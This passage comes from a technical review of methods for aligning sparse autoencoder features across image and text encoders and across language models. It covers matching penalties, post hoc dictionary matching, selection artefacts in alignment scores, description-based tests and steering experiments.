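Some of the improvement for CLIP may come from correcting a weakness of matching pursuit. A TopK autoencoder without the penalty already had a ratio of 1.98. Removing its one-modality latents lowered retrieval accuracy by 0.05, compared with 0.22 for matching pursuit without the penalty and 0.12 with it. However, the TopK autoencoder explained less variance, 0.78 compared with 0.84 for the penalized version.

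### Removing latents that respond to one modality

If the remaining one-modality latents carry no shared information, removing them should close the modality gap without making it harder to match images with captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by reconstructing embeddings from the bimodal latents alone. For CLIP, the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding fell from 0.72 to 0.04.

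The effect on matching was mixed. They measured how often the right match ranked first among 256 candidates:

| Encoder | Training data (LAION), all latents | Bimodal only | COCO, all latents | Bimodal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.882 | 0.760 | 0.534 | 0.430 |
| CLIP, larger version | 0.909 | 0.891 | 0.566 | 0.536 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.617 | 0.575 |
| OpenCLIP, larger version | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.678 | 0.633 |
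| SigLIP | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.636 | 0.581 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.636 | 0.600 |

On data like the training set, five of the encoders lost little or nothing. CLIP lost 12 percentage points, and every encoder lost at least 3 on COCO. Therefore, at least some one-modality latents still carry information that helps match images with captions.

Subtracting each modality's average embedding is a simpler way to close the gap, and it kept retrieval accuracy slightly higher on average. But it aligned only the averages, and the image and text embeddings still had clearly different distributions. When Dhimoïla and colleagues subtracted the training-data averages from COCO embeddings, a gap of 0.35 remained for CLIP, compared with 0.15 when they removed latents.

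The bimodal latents are more useful for editing a search. In the FashionIQ collection, each example has a photo of a garment, a description of a change such as a different colour, and a photo of the changed garment. Adding the description's embedding to the first photo's embedding usually gives a vector unlike that of any real image. For SigLIP2, a simple classifier could tell such vectors from real image embeddings 99% of the time. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the bimodal part of the description, the classifier's accuracy fell to 61%, while guessing would give 50%. Retrieval improved for all six encoders, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

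### When does a penalty merge two directions?

*Same Concept, Different Directions* calculates what these penalties do when one concept has an image direction $\phi$ and a text direction $\psi$. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is $\rho$. If the concept has strength $z$, the embeddings are $z\phi$ and $z\psi$. The autoencoder keeps at most one latent active, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. It has three options:

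- **Separate latents.** Each direction has its own latent, and reconstruction is perfect.
- **A shared latent.** Its best direction is halfway between $\phi$ and $\psi$. Both codes have the value $z\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, and the squared error in each modality averages $\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$.
- **No active latent.** The squared error is $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$ in each modality.

For the Iso-Energy penalty, the paper uses the dot product of the two codes instead of their cosine. The dot product is 0 for separate latents and $z^2(1+\rho)/2$ for a shared one. Sharing therefore has the lower loss if

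$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] - \lambda\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] < 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda > \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

The group-sparse loss averages $2\,\mathbb{E}[z]$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\mathbb{E}[z]$ for a shared one. Sharing is better than separate latents if

$$\lambda > \frac{(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\big(2-\sqrt{1+\rho}\big)\,\mathbb{E}[z]}$$

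But the shared latent still incurs a penalty, which the autoencoder can avoid by leaving every latent inactive. This becomes the best option if

$$\lambda > \frac{\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\mathbb{E}[z]}$$

Take $\rho = 0.5$, $\mathbb{E}[z] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 2$. The total losses are then:

| Option | With the Iso-Energy penalty | With the group-sparse loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $0$ | $2\lambda$ |
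| Shared latent | $1 - 1.5\lambda$ | $1 + 1.22\lambda$ |
| No active latent | $4$ | $4$ |

The Iso-Energy penalty merges the two directions at weights above about 0.67. The group-sparse loss merges them above about 1.29 and stops the concept from activating in either modality above about 2.45. Merging adds an error of $0.25\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 0.5$ per modality, a quarter of the embedding's average squared length. This error occurs with either penalty as long as both modalities use the same decoder.

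These thresholds depend on scale, so they may be closer to the weights researchers use than they seem. If 32 perpendicular latents contribute equally to an embedding of length 1, each has a strength of about 0.18. The group-sparse loss would then merge directions with a cosine of 0.5 at weights above about 0.11. At Kaushik and colleagues' weight of 0.05, it would merge only directions with a cosine above about 0.8. This is a rough estimate, since real embeddings contain many concepts at once and the calculation leaves out masking. Such limited merging could still help explain why so many one-modality latents remained. The Iso-Energy thresholds are harder to apply, because the original penalty uses the cosine between whole codes.

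### Matching separate dictionaries afterwards

*Same Concept, Different Directions* proposes to avoid the trade-off as follows:

1. Train one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, using only the reconstruction error.
2. Run both on image-caption pairs and correlate every image latent with every text latent.
3. Find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, using the Hungarian algorithm.
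4. Renumber the text latents so that matched latents have the same index.

Renumbering leaves the directions unchanged, so it cannot affect reconstruction. The paper compares this method with a single shared autoencoder, with and without each penalty. All versions have the same total number of parameters, so each of the two separate dictionaries has about half as many latents as the shared one. They learned from 2.8 million pairs of CLIP embeddings, with 32 active latents per input. The first two percentages show how often a correct match ranked first on COCO, and the last shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

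| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| With the Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| With the group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate autoencoders, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate autoencoders, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

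Matching afterwards more than doubles the retrieval scores of the best alternative, but the group-sparse loss is slightly better on ImageNet. Its higher reconstruction error could be a result of merging. All the codes still lose a lot of information, since their accuracy is well below the zero-shot accuracy of about 60% that Dhimoïla and colleagues measured for this encoder's original embeddings.

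The Iso-Energy result may be due more to the set-up than to the penalty itself, because Dhimoïla and colleagues developed the penalty for matching pursuit and this comparison uses TopK. The scores also varied considerably between runs, so the penalty may have had little effect.

The matched dictionaries differ from the penalized ones both in when they are aligned and in having separate decoders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing. SPARC and Universal SAEs align codes during training but use a separate decoder for each stream, which avoids the drawback of merging. The paper tested neither method, so its results favour separate decoders but don't show that alignment has to wait until after training.

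Matching afterwards also did best for individual concepts. For each of the 65 COCO object categories, the researchers again picked the best image latent and the best text latent, and checked whether they had the same index. They did for 29 categories with matched dictionaries, 18 with the Iso-Energy penalty, 16 with the plain shared autoencoder and 5 with the group-sparse loss. So the group-sparse loss can improve classification that uses the whole code even when the best latents for an object differ between images and text.

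### Do other encoders give the same ranking?

The retrieval ranking mostly holds for the other encoders that the paper tested, but the ImageNet results are less favourable to matching afterwards:

| Encoder | Test | Shared | Iso-Energy | Group-sparse | Matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger version | image to text | 18.2% | 16.8% | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| | ImageNet | 38.9% | 39.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |
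| OpenCLIP | image to text | 8.9% | 9.2% | 10.1% | 21.0% |
| | ImageNet | 18.7% | 18.9% | 34.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenCLIP, larger version | image to text | 26.5% | 27.1% | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| | ImageNet | 50.9% | 50.3% | 53.9% | 42.4% |

Matching features after training gives the highest image-to-text and text-to-image scores for all three encoders, although the image-to-text result is nearly tied for the larger OpenCLIP. On ImageNet, the group-sparse loss scores highest for all three. There, matching afterwards does worse than even a shared autoencoder with no alignment loss for the two larger encoders.

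One possible reason is that many ImageNet categories are rare in ordinary captions. Post hoc matching learns which latents correspond only from pairs that activate both. In a shared dictionary, a text about a rare dog breed can activate an image latent because its embedding points in a similar direction. If the larger encoders align rare concepts better, a shared dictionary would benefit more than post hoc matching.

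Which method works better also depends on the number of active latents. For the smaller CLIP encoder with 16 active latents per input, matching afterwards scored higher than the group-sparse loss on both image-to-text retrieval (13.3% against 5.1%) and ImageNet (22.9% against 20.3%). With 64, the group-sparse loss scored slightly higher on image-to-text retrieval (11.8% against 11.2%) and much higher on ImageNet (33.0% against 19.3%). The matched codes became worse at both tasks when the number rose from 32 to 64, although reconstruction improved. Perhaps the additional latents are weaker and harder to match correctly.

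The current evidence favours matching afterwards for finding captions and tracing single concepts, and the group-sparse loss for recognising categories.

### Finding shared directions before the sparse code

*SCoCCA* (2026) uses the pairs earlier, to choose the dictionary itself. It applies canonical correlation analysis, which finds one direction in the image embeddings and one in the text embeddings such that the projections onto them are as strongly correlated as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of directions. It then turns these pairs into a bank of concept directions. To describe a new embedding, it keeps the bank fixed and solves a Lasso problem, which balances reconstruction error against the sum of the absolute values in the code.

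Because *SCoCCA* pairs image and text directions first, the two directions in a pair can differ, and no latents need matching later. However, canonical correlation analysis cannot produce more pairs than the embeddings have dimensions, which is 512 for the smaller CLIP models. Sparse autoencoders for the same models typically have thousands of latents. *SCoCCA* therefore seems better suited to a limited set of concepts, and its main experiments use 500 ImageNet categories.

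### Pairs, capacity and one-to-one concepts

All these methods need paired data, but at different stages. The group-sparse loss and the Iso-Energy penalty use pairs throughout training. Kaushik and colleagues suggest applying their loss to the available pairs and training on the remaining data with reconstruction alone, but they have not tested this. Separate autoencoders don't need pairs until the matching step, so researchers could train them on unrelated collections of images and text.

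The matching step still needs enough image-caption pairs for rare concepts. In a collection of 2.8 million pairs, a concept that appears in one image in 100,000 occurs about 28 times, and some of those captions won't mention it. *Same Concept, Different Directions* also warns that co-activation is a less accurate guide when captions describe their images poorly.

Separate dictionaries need more capacity because they store every shared concept twice. On the paper's artificial embeddings, two half-sized autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings less accurately than a shared one when the image and text directions were identical, but more accurately when the directions differed slightly.

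One-to-one matching also assumes that each image latent has exactly one counterpart in text. But an image latent may correspond to several text latents, and some latents, such as those for badly cropped photos, should have no partner. The Hungarian algorithm may pair them anyway, so researchers interpreting individual pairs should discard pairs with low correlations.

For retrieval, researchers can relax the assumption. *Same Concept, Different Directions* compared several ways of matching the same two dictionaries, with one run for each:

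| Matching method | What it allows | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | one partner per latent | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Sinkhorn | several partners with different weights | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Canonical correlation analysis, 1,024 dimensions | mixtures of latents | 20.9% | 12.3% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | a rotation or reflection of the whole code | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Orthogonal Procrustes, the most successful method, can spread one text latent over many image latents. This makes whole codes easier to compare, but latents no longer have one-to-one matches that a researcher could label once for both modalities.

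## Do high alignment scores show that features share a meaning?

High alignment scores are weak evidence of shared meaning if the method guarantees part of the score. SPARC and SharedSAE can make every stream use the same latents for the same input. A latent is then active on the same inputs in every stream, even if it represents different concepts in them.

### Agreement that comes from the selection rule

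Suppose stream A responds to what a photograph shows, while stream B's scores have nothing to do with the photograph. The code has two latents, and only one can be active at a time:

| Photograph | Stream A's scores | Stream B's scores | Selected jointly | Selected by B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first bus | 3, 0 | 0.2, 1.0 | latent 1 | latent 2 |
| second bus | 3, 0 | 0.9, 0.3 | latent 1 | latent 1 |
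| first dog | 0, 3 | 0.9, 0.5 | latent 2 | latent 1 |
| second dog | 0, 3 | 0.1, 0.6 | latent 2 | latent 2 |

Joint selection adds the streams' scores, so latent 1 is active on the two buses in both streams. Its activations correlate at 0.74 with zeros included, and its top examples in stream B are all buses. When selection in stream B uses only its own scores, latent 1 is active on one bus and one dog, and the correlation is 0. Normalizing the scores first, as SharedSAE does, would not change this, because the joint selections stay the same in all four rows.

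The SPARC ablation results look less impressive in this light. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues got 89% of the full method's gain in label overlap by adding shared selection without cross-reconstruction. Decoders trained with shared selection can learn matching concepts, so some of that gain may be real, but the overlap score doesn't show how much.

In every stream, a SPARC latent's most frequent label applies to about 53% of all the images on which the latent is active. If a stream's activation strengths were random, roughly half of its top 50 images would therefore still have that label. The actual share for captions was 65%, so the strengths probably carry some information about the concept, although picking the most frequent label from a small sample also raises the share slightly.

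Crosscoders are the extreme case, because the models share each latent's value and the correlation would always be 1.

The problem also occurs outside sparse codes. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of neural representations from different subjects, tested alignment methods on data with a known amount of shared structure. A flexible enough map could raise the measured agreement above the true value.

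### Letting each model select alone

The simplest remedy is to run each model alone and let it select its own latents. On the four language models that Ognev and colleagues studied, this lowered SPARC's mean variance explained from 0.732 to 0.613, with by far the largest drop for Gemma 3. When they replaced Gemma's activations with SPARC's reconstructions, they recovered only 33% of its prediction quality, compared with 90–93% for the other models.

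Solo selection also reversed the order of the methods by correlation. The table shows the median correlation of a latent's activations across models:

| Method | All models select | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.785 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.00 |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

SharedSAE's score is close to the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same model, Qwen3. About 86% of SharedSAE's latents had a correlation above 0.5, compared with 35% for the matched separate dictionaries.

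SPARC's median correlation of zero overstates how much its models disagree. For the same token, its four models still had 49 of their 128 latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. The three pairs that include Gemma had median correlations of 0.74 to 0.77, because Gemma uses only a small set of latents on which the models agree. The other three pairs also use thousands of rare latents, for which the median correlation was zero, so SPARC aligned about a quarter of its dictionary.

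For a fairer comparison, Ognev and colleagues took the same number of latents from every method, the 13,065 most used, and counted how many of each latent's 50 most activating text positions were the same in two models. The median was 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for the Universal SAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for the matched dictionaries. The Universal SAE therefore aligns its most used latents fairly well, despite its median correlation of zero.

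They also measured how many models use each latent. If model $m$ selects the latent $n_m$ times, the effective number of models is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}$$

The measure is 4 if four models select the latent equally often and 1 if only one model selects it. If one model selects it 1,000 times and the other three 100 times each, the measure is $1{,}300^2 / 1{,}030{,}000 \approx 1.6$. Most SharedSAE latents are close to 4. But like firing entropy, the measure can be high when models use a latent equally often on different texts. Two measures of balanced use gave 3.88 and 3.90 for SharedSAE, but randomly pairing latents of similar frequency gave 3.65 and 3.43.

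The agreement on individual tokens is more convincing, because chance would give about 3 latents in common instead of 59. Reconstructions that used only these common latents explained 73% of the variance, compared with 80% for all 128.

Solo selection can also hide agreement. A latent may respond in every model but be strong enough to be selected in only one. Ognev and colleagues examined 66 latents that seemed specific to one model and had little or no measurable correlation with the others. When they skipped the selection step and used the raw scores, they found that 41 of the 66 were shared. Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

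Even solo selection doesn't make the test independent of training, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, because training rewarded the models for selecting the same latents with similar strengths. They also ran a check that doesn't involve selection, testing whether latents with similar decoder directions in one model also have similar directions in another. The agreement was 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled latents, so the models share some structure, but much less than the activation correlations suggest.

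### Does one description fit every model?

The training loss never refers to descriptions, so they provide a more independent test. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four scores for how well a description fits a latent:

- **Clarity:** a language model writes texts that match the description, and the score shows how reliably these activate the latent more than ordinary texts do.
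- **Responsiveness:** the score shows how reliably real texts that express the concept activate the latent more than other real texts do.
- **Purity:** the score is high if the latent's strongest activations are all on texts that express the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** the score shows how much changing the latent increases the share of generated texts that express the concept.

Clarity is $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the fraction of comparisons in which a matching text activates the latent more strongly than an ordinary one. A clarity of 0.9 therefore requires the matching text to activate it more strongly in 95% of comparisons. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the latent switched off and in 28% at the best setting, the faithfulness score is $(0.28 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10) = 0.2$.

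Ognev and colleagues applied these tests to 100 SharedSAE latents. They wrote one label for each latent from the texts that activated it most across all the models, then tested the label in each model. They counted a label as clear if its clarity was at least 0.9:

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness | Share that were clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared label, in models where it was clear | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 10.6% |
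| A label for each model, where clear | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 21.7% |
| Separate dictionaries, where clear | 0.95–0.98 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.37–0.45 | 0.32–0.41 | 4.1–10.2% |
| One shared label, clear in at least one model, tested in all | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 17.2% |

Only 10.6% of label-model combinations passed. Separate dictionaries did no better, so the low pass rate is better evidence of a problem with automatic labelling than with sharing. But the good scores in the first row come only from the roughly 40 of 400 combinations that passed. With so few, the lack of a significant difference in faithfulness between shared and separate dictionaries is not strong evidence that they are equally good.

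The last row is the best evidence that labels transfer. Labels that were clear in one model had an average clarity of 0.85 when tested across all the models. The average for the other models alone is probably somewhat lower, because the 0.85 seems to include the model in which each label had already been found clear.

Scores for the same latent were also highly correlated between models, at about 0.92 for clarity, responsiveness and purity. However, this calculation included labels that fit poorly in every model. Some labels were too vague to identify much. Two different latents were both labeled "word-initial uppercase fragment" in most models, and for one of them the label written for Llama was "class or gourmet".

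In a second test, Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 latents separately in each of four models, then compared the labels. For 88 of the latents, the labels described the same concept in all four models, and 15 of these concepts were abstract topics or patterns of discourse. The team had mostly chosen latents that all the models used and whose activations already agreed, so the result does not apply to the whole dictionary. It does show that when the activations of such latents agree, their descriptions usually agree too.

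A good description still doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries while freezing or constraining some of the random starting weights. These scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, and did about as well at editing facts in the model. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to the starting point, so the restriction is looser than it sounds. Even so, the 88 matching labels don't prove that there are 88 true features without a similar baseline for shared dictionaries.

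### The same trigger, a different use

Latents in two models can activate on the same inputs but affect the output differently. If a latent adds the direction $d$ to the model's activations and later layers respond to the direction $r$, its effect is proportional to $r \cdot d$. Reconstruction trains $d$ to fit the model's activations, but does not depend on $r$. Suppose a latent for French text has $d = (1, 0)$ in two models. If the later layers that make French words more likely respond to $(0.9, 0)$ in one model and $(0, 0.9)$ in the other, the latent has an effect of 0.9 in the first and none in the second. The latent's own activations and description would still be identical in both models.

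Something similar may happen in fine-tuning, where some shared crosscoder latents point in different directions in the base and fine-tuned models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents often respond to a single token. They consider it an open problem whether crosscoder features reflect real differences in computation.

Even within one model, what activates a latent poorly predicts how the latent affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lists the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most and computes two scores from them. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of a token on the list. Few latents score high on both. In Gemma 2, one latent that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of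 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair.

Ognev and colleagues computed both scores for labelled SharedSAE latents and found average correlations across models of 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A latent's score in one model therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores in another, so its role is partly shared at best.

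They also added each latent's direction to the activations and checked which tokens it promoted. For 280 latents chosen in much the same way as the 90, the median overlap between two models' top 30 tokens was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The overlap understates the similarity, because a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3. But latents for word fragments promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

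### Steering several models with one latent

Ognev and colleagues then steered all four models with each of 12 shared latents. They added the latent's direction while the model generated text, and language models judged whether the text expressed the latent's concept and was coherent. When the direction was added at the strength typical of a strongly active latent, the share of texts expressing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but the texts became noticeably less coherent. Random latents added at the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points.

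The latents for rock layers and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and the years in citations didn't work in any model at any strength. This shows that a latent can have the same trigger in all four models without being a way to produce the concept in any of them. It doesn't show that the models use these latents differently, since the latents failed in every model.

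Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap within single models between what activates a latent and what the latent does. They looked for latents involved in translation and varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instructions. In Gemma 2, 22 latents recurred in all four settings used for the search. Doubling one of them improved translations in all 23 settings tested, and setting it to zero made them worse in all 23. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects in the four original settings. Gemma 3 also had 22 recurring latents, and one clearly stood out, but six others also changed translation quality in the expected direction every time, by smaller amounts. The number of latents with a shared effect therefore depends on how large an effect one requires.

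In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue more broadly against inferring shared reasoning from similar representations. They compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, using whole activations instead of latents. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. Probes trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, but removing the directions the probes used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers.

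Parts of this case are weak. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probes transferred little information. A direction can also predict whether an answer is right without producing the answer. The similarity figures are hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the paper reports elsewhere for deep layers. Its most useful result for feature alignment may be a baseline in which untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A high similarity score can therefore come from the architecture and the inputs alone.

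### Controls for a claim of shared meaning

A convincing claim needs results from solo selection, measured over the same number of latents for every method. Training on deliberately mismatched pairs would test the forcing even more directly. If SPARC still gave a high label overlap when trained on shuffled captions, that would be how much overlap the method produces without correctly matched pairs.

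An alignment score also needs a baseline of mismatched latents that are active about equally often. Ognev and colleagues drew 100 such sets for SharedSAE and got correlations of about 0. For post hoc matching, the baseline has to include the search for partners, which can find high correlations even in noise. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), for example, shifts all of one model's activations in time, which preserves their gradual changes but breaks the pairing, and then solves the matching problem again for every shift. It also repeats the matching on 30 random sets of features.

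Held-out models and texts show whether the agreement extends beyond the training data. On Wikipedia articles, which were not in SharedSAE's training data, the median correlation under solo selection was 0.72. Models added to the frozen dictionary reached the same 0.785 as the original four. This is good evidence that the latents were not tailored to the original models, but the new encoders and decoders still learned from paired texts and the original models' selections. Scoring the existing labels with FADE in the added models would be a stronger test, because the training does not optimize for FADE scores.

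Finally, researchers have to intervene on the latents, preferably on a random sample instead of ones that already agree. They should compare a latent's effects in two models with its effects in different contexts within one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* treats this variation across contexts as something to measure. If steering one model with a religion latent affects a news report and a recipe differently, a difference between two models may have nothing to do with alignment.
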